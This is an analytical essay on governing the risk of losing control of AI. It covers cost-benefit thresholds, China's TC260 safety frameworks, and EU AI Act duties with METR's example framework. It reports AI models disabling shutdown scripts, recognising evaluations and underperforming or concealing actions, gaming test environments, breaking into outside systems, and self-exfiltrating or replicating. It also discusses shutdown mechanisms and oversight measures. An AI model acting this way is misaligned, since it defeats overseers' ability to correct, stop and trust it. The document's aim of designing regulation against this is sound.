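The following figures are illustrative and do not describe any real measure. Suppose a safety measure costs $200 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $1 trillion loss by a tenth, for instance from 1 percent to 0.9 percent. If p is the yearly chance without the measure, the expected saving is

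p × 0.1 × $1 trillion = p × $100 billion

The measure pays for itself when the expected loss it prevents each year exceeds its yearly cost of $200 million, which happens when p is above 0.2 percent, or 1 in 500. In general, the break-even chance is the yearly cost divided by the product of the loss and the fraction by which the measure cuts the chance of that loss. The table shows how the break-even chance varies.

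| Yearly cost | Cut in the chance | Loss | Break-even yearly chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 million | 10% | $1 trillion | 0.2% (1 in 500) |
| $2 billion | 10% | $1 trillion | 2% (1 in 50) |
| $200 million | 1% | $1 trillion | 2% (1 in 50) |
| $200 million | 50% | $1 trillion | 0.04% (1 in 2,500) |
| $200 million | 10% | $100 billion | 2% (1 in 50) |
| $200 million | 10% | $10 trillion | 0.02% (1 in 5,000) |
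| $1 billion | 2% | $1 trillion | 5% (1 in 20) |

Public debate concentrates on how likely the disaster is, but how much the policy would reduce that likelihood matters just as much, and nobody has measured it. An official who is sure the yearly chance is 1 percent should still reject the policy if it cuts that chance by only a hundredth, to 0.99 percent.

At the UK's likelihood cut-off of 1 in 100,000 a year, the same calculation gives an expected saving of $1 million a year, so the measure would pay for itself only against a loss of $200 trillion or more. That makes the cut-off sensible for most risks, but applying it to a risk that might include human extinction decides the question before anyone has discussed the size of the loss.

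### Why the sum is contestable

The trillion-dollar figure applies only if the world carries on afterwards and can pay. A permanent loss of control might leave no one able to pay, and there is no agreed price for that. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008), Sunstein, an American law professor, complains that "irreversible" is poorly defined, because time runs one way and every loss is in a sense irreversible. A framework that uses the word should specify what people would be unable to restore.

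Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, recommends that regulators who lack information about an irreversible harm buy an "option" to prevent it later, much as an investor pays for the right to decide at a later date. Requiring developers to build and test a way to shut down their models would be such an option. The shutdown mechanism would cost money now and might never be needed, but without it a later government might be unable to prevent the harm.

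Unknown probabilities cause a different problem, since a weighted sum of outcomes includes only those that somebody has thought of. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) gives a formal condition for when the unlisted outcomes should decide the choice. All of them go into one residual category, which is given a weight. Under one decision rule, the safe option is preferred if that weight, multiplied by the safe option's smallest advantage in the residual category, exceeds the risky option's weighted advantage across the listed outcomes.

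Suppose the known yearly chance in the example is 0.1 percent. The measure then loses $100 million a year on the listed outcomes. If the residual category of unlisted outcomes has a weight of 0.1 percent, the measure is still worth taking if its net benefit there would exceed $100 billion. Nobody can observe either the weight or the benefit. The condition also favors caution only if the unlisted outcomes are mostly bad, and someone who expects unforeseen cures from AI will assume they are mostly good. Still, it makes clear that the two sides would have to argue about how likely the unlisted outcomes are and how much the measure would help if they occurred.

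Officials can also use the example to calculate the value of waiting. Suppose they think the yearly chance is equally likely to be 1 percent or 0.02 percent. If it is 1 percent, the measure gains $800 million a year after costs. If it is 0.02 percent, the measure loses $180 million. Acting without knowing which is right gains $310 million a year on average. Officials who knew would act only in the first case and gain $400 million a year on average, so the knowledge is worth $90 million a year. A reporting scheme that settled the question for $20 million would be well worth the cost.

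A government may still do better to act before the scheme's results arrive. If the results take a year, waiting gives up an expected $310 million, whereas a government that acts at once can drop the measure if the lower figure turns out to be right. Waiting is better only if acting has a large, unrecoverable cost. In this example, that one-off cost would have to be more than $620 million, because waiting gives officials an even chance of never having to pay it. Whether early action makes sense therefore depends a good deal on how easily a government can undo it.

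### Objections to acting early

Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, calls the strong form of the principle "literally paralyzing". Every option, including doing nothing, creates some risk, so a rule against creating risks forbids every option. Delaying a model, for example, might prevent an accident but also delay a medical treatment. Sachs quotes similar criticism from Jonathan Adler, who argues that the principle overlooks the harm people suffer when a technology does not arrive. Sachs replies that a regulator can make the proponent show that benefits exceed costs, which makes the trade-off central to the decision. That is a good answer for a particular licensing scheme, but it does not justify the principle as a general rule for every risk, and Sachs concedes that nobody should use it as one.

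Early rules may also protect large firms from competition. Bommasani and colleagues warn against burdensome requirements that favour established companies, and Sunstein cites European farmers who invoked precaution against American competitors growing genetically modified crops. Exempting small companies works poorly for AI, because a developer with few employees can build one of the most capable models. Bommasani and colleagues therefore advise against thresholds that rely on general measures of company size. Exempting less capable models instead would protect most newcomers while still covering a small company that builds a dangerous model.

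A government might also focus on the wrong danger. Sunstein argues that people give too much weight to hazards that come easily to mind, and react to how bad an outcome would be while neglecting how unlikely it is. This is a fair worry about escaped AI, which is a familiar film plot. *Dark Speculation* (2025) raises the question of what happens when a regulator "dramatically overestimates" a catastrophe and so delays a useful technology. Uuk and colleagues take loss of control seriously, but do not want regulators to divert resources to it from better-evidenced risks. Regulators can partly address these concerns by choosing measures that serve several purposes. Uuk and colleagues note that tests of replication and persuasion are also relevant to deliberate misuse, so the money is not wasted if no system ever tries to escape. Bommasani and colleagues add that regulators need the power to replace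 a bad metric, as well as to adjust its value.

The most politically powerful objection is that a cautious country will fall behind its rivals. JD Vance, the US vice president, made a similar argument at the Paris summit in February 2025. Bommasani and colleagues reply that safety failures would damage the reputation of American AI abroad, and that compulsory seat belts did not make American carmakers less competitive. This reply works if countries are competing for customers, but it is less convincing if they are competing to reach a decisive capability first, because a safer product would do little to make up for coming second. Countries in that kind of race would need a rule that also binds their rivals.

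### Objections to waiting

Bommasani and colleagues argue that acting early may be easier and less expensive than acting later. The internet's designers built its early protocols for a small community whose members trusted one another, and governments later found the resulting weaknesses hard to remove. Bommasani and colleagues also cite the Stern Review, a British government study of climate change, which put the cost of cutting emissions at about 1 percent of world output a year and the cost of inaction at between 5 and 20 percent. The climate comparison is weaker than it looks because Stern could draw on decades of physical measurements, and no similar data exist for calculating the cost of losing control of AI. Those who favor waiting can also cite the *International AI Safety Report*'s point that measures based on thin evidence may not work.

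Evidence may also stay hidden if the people who hold it have reasons to keep it private. Tobacco companies confirmed the dangers of smoking in their own research while paying for public statements that stressed uncertainty. As some readers of the California draft pointed out, AI companies are more open than tobacco companies were, since many publish safety reports and invite outside testers. But in the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, the major developers averaged only 31 percent for openness about how they reduce risks and 15 percent for openness about their models' effects after release. The risk that companies will withhold evidence is a strong argument for compulsory disclosure, though it does not by itself justify restrictions on what developers may build.

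The most convincing evidence of an irreversible harm would be the harm itself. Sceptics can answer that lesser failures would come first and serve as warnings, and the control incidents of 2026, which operators contained, support this view. But a warning helps only if someone has already decided how to respond to it. A government that chooses to wait should therefore write down which events would make it act.

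### Telling which approach a document takes

The best guide to whether a government will act before harm is shown is usually a framework's operative clauses, particularly those that specify what triggers a duty and who must supply the evidence. Preambles are a poor guide because nearly every government says it supports both safety and innovation. China's "inclusive and prudent" principle, for instance, is compatible with several approaches.

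| Approach | What starts a duty | Who must supply evidence | Typical wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | Proven harm or proven risk | The regulator or the injured person | "where it is established that" |
| Weak precaution | A credible threat of serious harm | The regulator, after a scientific evaluation | "lack of certainty is no reason for delay" |
| Strong precaution | The intention to build or release | The developer, in advance | "unless the developer demonstrates" |
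| Capability trigger | A test result, or a stand-in such as compute | Whoever runs the test | "if a model can ..., the developer shall" |
| Information first | Being a developer of a covered model | The developer, continuously | "publish", "report within" |

Many documents combine these approaches. The EU's duties, for example, start from a compute threshold but then require developers to assess and reduce risks. Regardless of its preamble, a mixed document is closer to waiting if an unclear test result lets the developer proceed, and closer to precaution if it means the developer must hold back or add safeguards.

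Some capability rules require developers to watch for a named dangerous ability but do not specify what they must do when they find it, so these rules serve only to gather information. Some reporting laws, by contrast, let a regulator suspend a model based on what it learns. In practice, these laws act as triggers for intervention, and the regulator decides case by case where the threshold lies.

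## Writing the risk into national guidance: China

China has published a version of its AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024, and all three versions cover loss of control. The 2024 version listed it last among the ethical risks, as a future possibility. By 2026, the framework also described it as a fault in existing models. None of the versions is binding, so their effect depends on how regulators and standards committees use them.

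### Who writes the frameworks and why they do not bind

National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260) drafts the frameworks. It writes many of China's technical standards for AI under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet, data and AI. According to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), TC260 prepared the 2026 version with a state research institute for cyberspace, a technical centre of the CAC, other research bodies and companies. Sheehan and Singer's *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025) reports that the acknowledgments of the 2025 version list Alibaba and Huawei. Companies that later rules would govern therefore help to write the list of risks. They know how the models work, but they may prefer wording that requires little of them.

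TC260 cannot create legal duties by publishing a framework. Sheehan and Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US research institute, compare the framework to the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. But they expect China to turn its guidance into binding standards and rules much faster than the United States does. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng calls version 3.0 a benchmark that regulators may follow when they supervise AI products.

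### Version 1.0: the last of the ethical risks

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) divides risks into those inherent in the technology and those that arise from its use. Loss of control is the last risk listed, under ethical risks, after discrimination and challenges to the traditional social order. The single sentence on it, in the official English text, warns of AI "autonomously acquiring external resources, conducting self-replication", becoming self-aware, seeking power and trying to take control from humans.

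The Chinese original seems more cautious than the official English. AsiaOne reports it as saying that such a future "could not be ruled out", whereas the official English simply states that there is a risk. The official translations are not always consistent, so it is worth checking quotations from the frameworks against the Chinese. The English table of contents of version 3.0, for example, translates the same Chinese term as "secondary" risks in one heading and "derivative" risks in another.

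The sentence also groups self-awareness with resource acquisition and self-replication, which a drafter should keep separate. Researchers can observe whether a model acquires resources or copies itself, and they already test for both. There is no agreed test for self-awareness, and a system would not need to be self-aware to escape control. Including it makes the whole risk sound speculative and gives sceptical officials an excuse to ignore the parts that researchers can test.

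Classifying the risk as ethical also had a practical drawback, because TC260 matches countermeasures to risk categories. Its first countermeasure for ethical risks is to filter training data and verify outputs, which may make a model less discriminatory but will not stop it from copying itself to another server.

Elsewhere in version 1.0, "loss of control" has a more ordinary meaning. TC260 uses it for failures of driving or medical diagnosis AI that improper use or an outside attack might cause. Version 3.0 also covers a single robot going out of control in a warehouse or a fleet. The Chinese word, *shikong*, is the same in all these cases, so counting its appearances is a poor way to measure official concern about AI escaping human control.

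The first governance principle in version 1.0 is to be "inclusive and prudent", which means encouraging innovation and tolerating new uses of AI while taking timely measures against risks to national security, the public interest or individual rights. By version 3.0, TC260 had expanded the inclusive half to provide for regulatory sandboxes and room to make and correct mistakes, and the prudent half to also cover risks to human survival and development.

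This principle lets officials act on a risk before any harm occurs. But it does not specify how credible the risk must be, or whether the regulator or the developer must supply the evidence. An official could cite it equally well to approve a new AI agent or to block it.

### Version 2.0: a sudden leap and a way to stop the system

TC260 released version 2.0 on 15 September 2025. SESEC, a project that posts a European standards expert to China, reports in *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* that the new version kept the overall structure and added detail. According to Wen, this version introduced the category of derivative risks, which includes effects on employment.

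The account of loss of control also became more specific. In this account, AI might make a sudden, unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence, then acquire resources, replicate itself and seek power. If such leaps are possible, periodic testing offers less protection, because a model's abilities could become dangerous between two tests. Safeguards would need to be in place before anyone had seen the abilities they guard against.

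TC260 added a governance principle, "trusted application, preventing loss of control". AsiaOne reports that an expert interpretation, which later appeared on the CAC's website, said the principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival and mentioned the possibility of "AI breaking loose". *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) notes that TC260 also called for more consensus on tackling the risk together.

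Two passages are more technical. An appendix on trustworthy AI begins with human control and calls for a control system at critical stages so that people keep the final decision. TC260 also recommends "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. A circuit breaker would stop an AI system automatically, for instance when an agent opens network connections its task does not require. One-click control leaves the decision to a person. A circuit breaker reacts faster but will sometimes interrupt harmless work, while a person may hesitate or not be watching.

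Both mechanisms work only on computers that the operator controls, so they would not reach a copy running on somebody else's server, and a developer cannot use them on an open-weight model that other people have downloaded. This is a serious gap for China because its developers have released so many open models. Sheehan and Singer found version 2.0's remedy for flaws in such models unsatisfying because TC260 proposed only to strengthen the assessment of how the flaws spread. In version 3.0, TC260 acknowledged that people can remove an open model's safeguards and that no update can repair every copy. It also criticised closed models because outsiders cannot easily audit them.

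Version 2.0 also introduced risk grading based on an AI system's level of intelligence, its application, and the scale of its use. These factors suit finished products. A shopping assistant with a hundred million users would score high on scale, and an agent that helps run a power grid would score high on application.

The grading criteria are less suitable for loss of control. A new model that a few engineers are testing inside a company has almost no users and no application yet, so only its intelligence could give it a high grade. Yet some of the most serious control incidents of 2026 happened during tests. The grade of a model in testing therefore depends heavily on how a regulator measures intelligence, and a sudden leap in intelligence would make any earlier measurement worthless.

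### Version 3.0: a fault in present models

The third version followed on 14 September 2026. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) lists possible escape from human control among the derivative risks, but it now also lists related behaviour among the inherent faults of models, alongside invented facts. Under the heading "behaviour deviating from expectations", it describes models that break rules to complete a task. They may obtain permissions and outside resources without authorisation, get around safeguards, deceive evaluators, hide their real abilities or refuse users' instructions.

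A box in the text gives examples, which TC260 attributes to industry reports:

- Some models kept working after users told them to shut down, by changing or disabling the shutdown script.
- Some recognised that they were in an evaluation, and deliberately performed worse or concealed what they had done in order to get a more favourable result.
- Some exploited flaws in their test environments to improve their scores, and broke into real outside systems.

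The last example fits the July 2026 intrusion by OpenAI's agents into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, although TC260 names no company or model.

This wording is much better than the sentence in version 1.0. It explains the behaviour in terms of the task the model is pursuing, so nobody has to decide whether the model is conscious or wants power. An evaluator can check each item. The change of category also makes it clearer who should act, since an inherent fault is primarily the developer's responsibility.

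The examples are still weak evidence. TC260 does not give dates, failure rates or test conditions. The box presents a refusal to shut down in a contrived experiment alongside a break-in at a real company, though the refusal is much less informative to an official. The examples are control incidents, or test results that suggest how one might happen. None is a loss of control as the *International AI Safety Report* uses the term, because the operators could still stop the systems.

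TC260 made a similar change to its treatment of cyberattacks. Version 1.0 covered people who use AI to attack computers. Version 3.0 also covers agents that decide on their own to attack while pursuing a legitimate task, and says a severe case could cause sudden, widespread disruption. A rule against misuse would not cover such an attack, because no person intended it.

In the preface, TC260 looks beyond individual models and says AI is already showing signs of speeding up its own development through recursive self-improvement. In version 2.0, the leap in intelligence was hypothetical. TC260 calls only for vigilance about whether the speed and direction of progress exceed people's ability to predict and control it.

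| Version | Where loss of control appears | What TC260 added |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (9 September 2024) | Last entry under ethical risks | A future AI that acquires resources, replicates itself and seeks power |
| 2.0 (15 September 2025) | Governance principle, risk scenario, appendix on trustworthy AI | A sudden leap in intelligence; circuit breakers and one-click control; grading by intelligence, application and scale |
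| 3.0 (14 September 2026) | Governance principle, derivative risks, inherent faults of models | Models that exceed their permissions, deceive evaluators and refuse instructions; signs of recursive self-improvement |

### How the guidance becomes standards and rules

TC260 began turning version 1.0 into standards within months. In January 2025 it published a draft plan for the technical standards needed to carry out the framework. By October some of them, on labelling AI-generated content, were in force. Ten days after releasing version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard for grading AI risks. Sheehan and Singer report that the drafters also want sector regulators to adapt the grading system to their fields.

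Industry can start the process too. In CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Tang Ning of the China Cybersecurity Industry Alliance says trade bodies can collect cases, share information on incidents and draw up standards for their members, and that some of these standards may become industry or national ones.

Government departments took the most important step on loss of control. On 8 May 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) issued guidelines on AI agents jointly with China's economic planning agency and its industry ministry. The CAC's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026) accompanied them. The guidelines appear meant to promote agents as well as restrain them, since their title pairs standardised use with innovation and the planning agency helped issue them. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI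 agents* (2026) argues that China had not previously treated agents systematically as a separate subject of governance. Earlier rules had concentrated on generative AI, content, data and the filing of models with regulators.

The guidelines call on developers to improve their ability to detect, intervene in, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents, according to AsiaOne. Under the guidelines, users should keep the final say over an agent's autonomous decisions. The guidelines also list "operational loss of control" as a security risk, alongside data poisoning and system vulnerabilities. Given the other risks listed, the phrase probably means an agent going wrong during its work, which is narrower than AI escaping human control altogether.

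AlgeriaTech, a technology news site, describes a further scheme that sorts an agent's decisions into those only the user may make, those that need the user's authorisation, and those the agent may make alone. It also reports compulsory filing, testing before deployment and the ability to recall agents in healthcare, finance, transport and public safety. If the report is accurate, these would be the strictest control measures in any of the documents. But a secondary report is weak evidence that they are mandatory, so anyone who wants to copy them should first check the Chinese text for penalties.

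Sorting decisions is useful even without penalties, because it limits what an agent can do by itself. An agent might be free to search for flights, need permission to buy a ticket, and have no power to change the user's bank password. But many harmless steps can add up to harm, and a user who approves each step may still not understand the whole plan.

Testing is less developed than the written guidance. Li Yangchun, of the state research institute that helped draft version 3.0, told CNR that companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results, and regulators do spot checks. In the same report, Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's technical centre, said China still lacks regular professional testing for poisoned training data, hidden flaws in open-source components, and the strength of safety guardrails. These are fairly basic security tests. Wang did not mention the harder task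 of checking whether a model is deceiving its evaluators.

### Xi Jinping's statement on human control

President Xi Jinping said at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that AI should "always remain under human control" and that authorities should pay close attention to its inherent and derivative risks. TC260 uses the same two categories. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes Xi as calling on people to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" and calling for laws, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems.

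Two months later TC260 used almost the same list in version 3.0, under its principle of preventing loss of control. The principle dates from 2025, so technical advisers probably put the idea into guidance first, Xi adopted it, and the advisers then rewrote the guidance in his words. An official who wants money or staff for testing can now cite Xi, which carries a lot of weight in the Chinese system.

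Xi did not announce a rule, a deadline or a new agency. A Foreign Ministry official, Sun Xiaobo, said at a UN meeting in August that China was speeding up research into broader AI legislation, which is an early stage. MIRI, a US research institute, wants an international halt to the development of superintelligent AI, so it has an interest in finding Chinese statements that make an agreement look possible. Its quotations are good evidence of what Chinese leaders are willing to say in public, but not of what they would sign.

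### A guide for regulators or a diplomatic document

Foreign readers disagree about whom the frameworks are for. The passages on loss of control may foreshadow rules for Chinese developers if TC260 is writing for Chinese regulators, but they may have little effect in China if it is writing for other governments.

Much evidence supports the diplomatic reading. *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (Lin, 2025) closely links version 1.0 to the Global AI Governance Initiative, China's proposal for international cooperation on AI. TC260 publishes an official English translation with each version. In its statement on version 2.0, reproduced in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, the CAC promises cooperation through multilateral mechanisms and benefits for all humanity. An expert told China Daily that the framework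 offered a "China solution" for global governance. In the week version 3.0 came out, Beijing also backed a UN-led framework for AI, as Free Press Journal's *China Calls For Global AI Governance Framework Amid Rising Concerns Over Technology* (2026) reports.

Some of the risks in the frameworks also seem intended as messages to Washington. In versions 1.0 and 3.0, TC260 lists export restrictions by "certain countries" as a threat to the supply of chips and software. This risk has no obvious connection to keeping AI under control, and a government borrowing the list should decide whether it wants trade disputes in a safety document.

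Sheehan and Singer nevertheless conclude that version 2.0 was mainly for a domestic audience. TC260 released it during China's own cybersecurity week rather than at the following week's UN General Assembly, which China used to present a different initiative. They also note that version 1.0 led to Chinese standards. Version 3.0 came out at the same domestic event a year later.

The later documents strengthen their case. Passages on faulty agent memory or disabled shutdown scripts are of little use to a diplomat, but a company's security team can act on them. In the May guidelines, Chinese departments also ask Chinese developers for control measures. In 2024 it was reasonable to read the single sentence on loss of control as a signal to other countries. By late 2026 the frameworks clearly still serve diplomacy, but that purpose alone no longer explains enough of the text.

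### A priority or an afterthought

Even a domestic document can include a risk to which nobody intends to devote many resources. Version 2.0 covers nearly thirty risks, and Sheehan and Singer observe that control over politically sensitive content has driven China's binding AI rules so far. Consistent with this, standards on labelling AI-generated content were among the first to take effect. Sheehan and Singer expect content control to remain a priority, and judge that China gives development more weight than risk in both words and practice.

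TC260 openly favors growth. In version 3.0, innovation is still the "first priority", in the same passage that treats development and security as equally important. An agency choosing between delaying a product and accepting an uncertain risk of losing control can cite that passage in support of release.

China's response to American proposals for a slowdown is weak evidence of how seriously its leaders take loss of control. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed pacing frontier development worldwide with Chinese cooperation. In The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026), an analyst said China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by US firms. A government might fear loss of control and still refuse a plan from its main competitor, especially one that could preserve the competitor's lead.

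One argument that China treats loss of control as a real priority is that, in two years, the risk went from the last sentence of a risk list to a governance principle, a subject the president addressed and part of the guidelines on agents. Prioritizing it also fits the Communist Party's interests. Sheehan and Singer point out that an AI system beyond human control would be beyond the party's control too. The party already worries about what chatbots might tell users, so it has reason to worry about agents that ignore instructions.

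On this evidence, the concern is real but ranks below content control and economic growth. Regulators' priorities will become clearer when these aims conflict. Delaying a commercially valuable model because it resisted shutdown, for example, would be much stronger evidence of those priorities than adding another principle to the next framework.

### What the drafting leaves out

The most obvious omission is a threshold. TC260's principle on grading refers to intelligence, application and scale but sets no cut-off for any of them, and Sheehan and Singer call the system in version 2.0 high-level and somewhat bureaucratic. California's law, by contrast, has a compute threshold, so a developer can work out in advance whether it is covered. Avoiding a fixed cut-off has some merit, since compute predicts danger poorly. But without one, two regulators could grade the same model differently, so a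 developer cannot predict the grade and plan its safeguards accordingly.

Version 3.0 also describes misbehaving models without setting out what should follow from the misbehavior. Suppose a developer finds that its new model sometimes disables the shutdown script. The entry lists this as a risk but does not specify whether one case in a thousand trials is acceptable, or whether the model may be released while engineers look for a remedy. In practice, a company under commercial pressure will decide both questions itself.

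The principles also do not identify a body with the power to halt a dangerous model. TC260 calls for an emergency response system but does not specify who would give the order to halt one. According to CNR's account of version 3.0, government departments are to improve rules, standards and monitoring, while companies are to build safety into each stage from design to retirement. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the China AI Safety and Development Association, which began work in February 2025, as the country's self-described counterpart to AI safety institutes elsewhere, but that title gives it no authority over developers.

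China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI allow regulators to order a provider to suspend its service if it refuses to correct violations. The measures apply to services for the public and exclude models that a company is still developing and has not offered to anyone. The regulators' clearest power to stop a model might therefore not cover one that escaped during internal testing.

Independent scrutiny is limited as well. AsiaOne reports that Chinese standards allow developers to commission outside safety assessments and envisage outside audits of open models. China has not proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies. An assessor chosen and paid by the developer may hesitate to report that the model deceived its evaluators, and other researchers have little chance to check if the model is closed.

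A non-binding framework could not fix all of this, because only a law or regulation can give an agency the power to stop a model. It could still recommend who should have that power and when they should use it. A government that wanted to turn TC260's description into a rule might write something like this, with its own figures:

> If a model disables or evades a shutdown mechanism during testing, the developer shall disconnect it from outside networks and notify the regulator within 24 hours. The regulator may prohibit further use until the developer demonstrates that it can stop the model by means the model cannot alter.

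The wording specifies a trigger, a deadline and an authority, and puts the burden of proof on the developer once a model fails the test. A model could pass only because it recognised the test, so the regulator would also need the power to investigate failures in ordinary use.

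## Making the risk a legal duty for developers: the European Union

In the EU, developers of the most advanced general-purpose AI models have a legal duty to assess and reduce the risk that people lose control of those models. The European Commission can fine developers that fail to do so. Article 55 of the AI Act creates this duty without mentioning loss of control, relying instead on a broad definition of systemic risk. A voluntary code of practice supplies most of the detail.

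### From recital 110 to Article 55

The AI Act opens with recitals, numbered paragraphs that explain the law and help courts interpret it but impose no duties. Recital 110 lists dangers that "international approaches" had already identified, including "unintended issues of control", a phrase also used in the Bletchley Declaration, and the risk of models copying themselves or training other models. The recital does not distinguish unauthorised copying from the copying that developers do every day.

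The binding definition is more abstract. A systemic risk must meet three conditions:

- It is specific to high-impact capabilities, meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models.
- It has a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of actual or "reasonably foreseeable" harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
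- It can spread at scale through the companies and products that rely on the model.

Loss of control fits this definition fairly well. The phrase "reasonably foreseeable" matters most to a drafter, because it covers harm that has not yet happened. The first condition, that the risk be specific to the most advanced models, is more awkward because an ability that only the best models have in 2026 may be ordinary in 2029. A developer could then argue that the risk no longer meets the condition, even though an older model that escaped control could do just as much damage.

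Article 55 gives providers, the companies that put these models on the market, four duties:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks from its development, release or use;
- track and report serious incidents;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

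According to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), the Commission included loss of human control among the risks that providers of the most advanced models must address. The Commission evidently does not consider this risk too speculative to count as systemic, and Recital 110 makes it difficult for a provider to argue that it is.

### Which models the duties cover

Under Article 51, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A chip performing 400 trillion useful operations a second would need almost 800 years to do that many, and 10,000 such chips would need about 29 days. California's threshold is ten times higher, so the EU's covers more models.

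Developers can contest the presumption, but they must show from the model's capabilities that it presents no systemic risk (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel.

The Commission's power to designate smaller models could matter for self-replication, since some of the models that copied themselves in Palisade Research's 2026 tests were fairly small. But to designate a model, the Commission must find that its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models, so a small model that was good at copying itself but otherwise unremarkable might not qualify.

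### How the code treats loss of control and self-replication

The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) turns Article 55 into ten commitments. It defines loss of control as the risk of "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".

This definition is broader than the one in the *International AI Safety Report*, because it does not require that regaining control be costly, and losing any one of the three abilities is enough. A model that people could switch off but not retrain would qualify. A model whose off switch worked 95 times in 100 would arguably qualify too, because the switch would not be reliable. The AI Act's requirement of a significant impact should exclude trivial cases.

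Signatories must always assess loss of control, even if they think it unlikely. They must also always assess three other "specified" risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

Self-replication has a lower status. The code lists it, along with deception and power-seeking, among the things from which loss of control "may emerge". It also appears in a list of capabilities, in the same entry as self-improvement and a model's ability to modify its own environment. It is missing from the list of tendencies, and the code never defines it. A signatory therefore has to consider self-replication, but one with other good evidence about control could defend not testing for it. A government that wants every developer to run a replication test should require it explicitly.

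The code is more concrete about self-exfiltration, in which a model gets its own weights out of secure storage, though this is only the first stage of replication. Signatories must defend against insider threats from AI models as well as from disgruntled employees. One listed defence is to isolate models in virtual machines. Signatories must also report self-exfiltration within days.

These security commitments do not apply to a model that is less capable than one anyone can download. The exemption makes sense for theft, because a thief could download the better model instead, but less sense for loss of control, because a weaker model could still spread and do damage.

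Signatories draw on three lists when they look for sources of risk. The entries most relevant to control are:

| Source of risk | What developers should consider |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | Working autonomously, planning far ahead, recognising an evaluation, evading oversight, replicating or improving itself, automating AI research |
| Tendencies | Departing from human intent, resisting changes to its goals, seeking power, colluding with other AI systems, disregarding the law |
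| Circumstances | Access to tools and computing power, the level of human oversight, weak security, how easily outsiders can remove safeguards |

The lists roughly match the ability, propensity and opportunity that Bengio and colleagues consider necessary for loss of control. The code uses the lists as prompts for the risk assessment and does not require a separate test for each entry.

### From identifying a risk to accepting it

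Each signatory writes a framework, a standing document on how it manages risk across its models. It must finish the framework at least two weeks before it puts a model on the market and give an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The signatory then takes each model through four steps.

Loss of control is already on the list of risks, so at the identification stage developers mostly write scenarios for it. For example, a coding agent with access to a company's servers might start a second copy of itself so that its job continues after a shutdown.

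To analyse the risk, the signatory evaluates the model and estimates the probability and severity of the harm. Its testers must try to bring out the model's full abilities and to minimise the chance that it deceives them. Independent outsiders must also evaluate the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the signatory has searched and found nobody qualified. The probability estimate can be a word such as "unlikely", which is reasonable for a risk nobody can quantify but can also hide a lack of analysis.

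To decide whether to accept a risk, the signatory compares the results with risk tiers it has defined itself. The tiers must be measurable and based on capabilities, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. The signatory also adds a safety margin to allow for flawed tests, safeguards that fail and abilities that improve after testing.

If the risk is not acceptable, the signatory must add safeguards and repeat the assessment before it goes ahead with developing, using or releasing the model. A company therefore cannot satisfy the code just by restricting a dangerous model to its own staff.

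The signatory records all this in a Model Report and normally gives it to the AI Office by the time the model goes on the market. In the report, the signatory justifies the decision to proceed and describes the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. The report includes at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The signatory publishes only a summary, and does so if it is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

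### METR's model framework

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has drafted a framework for an imaginary developer. The August version of its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) has two tiers for loss of control.

A model reaches the AI research tier if it succeeds half the time on realistic machine-learning projects that take an expert at least eight hours, or if it more than doubles the speed of researchers' work. Self-replication has no separate tier, but the sabotage tier covers a model that could undermine safety-critical work inside the company, for instance by disabling its monitoring, leaking its own weights, or setting up lasting rogue copies with substantial computing power.

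METR attaches safeguards to each stage of a model's life. For the research tier they are:

- **Before development:** security that would stop most malicious attackers and guard against self-exfiltration, and disclosure of the company's AI research capabilities to government bodies, safety organisations and the public.
- **Before internal use:** limits on the model's access, monitoring of the changes it makes to code and data, and tests of whether it can get around both. The company must also write a safety case, a structured argument that the model will not sabotage it or trigger an unsafe acceleration of AI progress. Its governance board and an outside organisation should both approve the safety case.
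- **Before outside release:** monitoring of whether customers are using the model to speed up AI development.

Most of these safeguards apply before customers have access to a model. This is the right emphasis for loss of control, because a developer's own staff are the first to work with its newest and least tested models.

In the November revision, METR specified when a developer should run lighter tests, including at every doubling of effective compute, at every further training phase, and before giving the model new tools or letting new teams use it. A key marks which clauses come from the EU code and which from California's Senate Bill 53, so a company could use one document for both.

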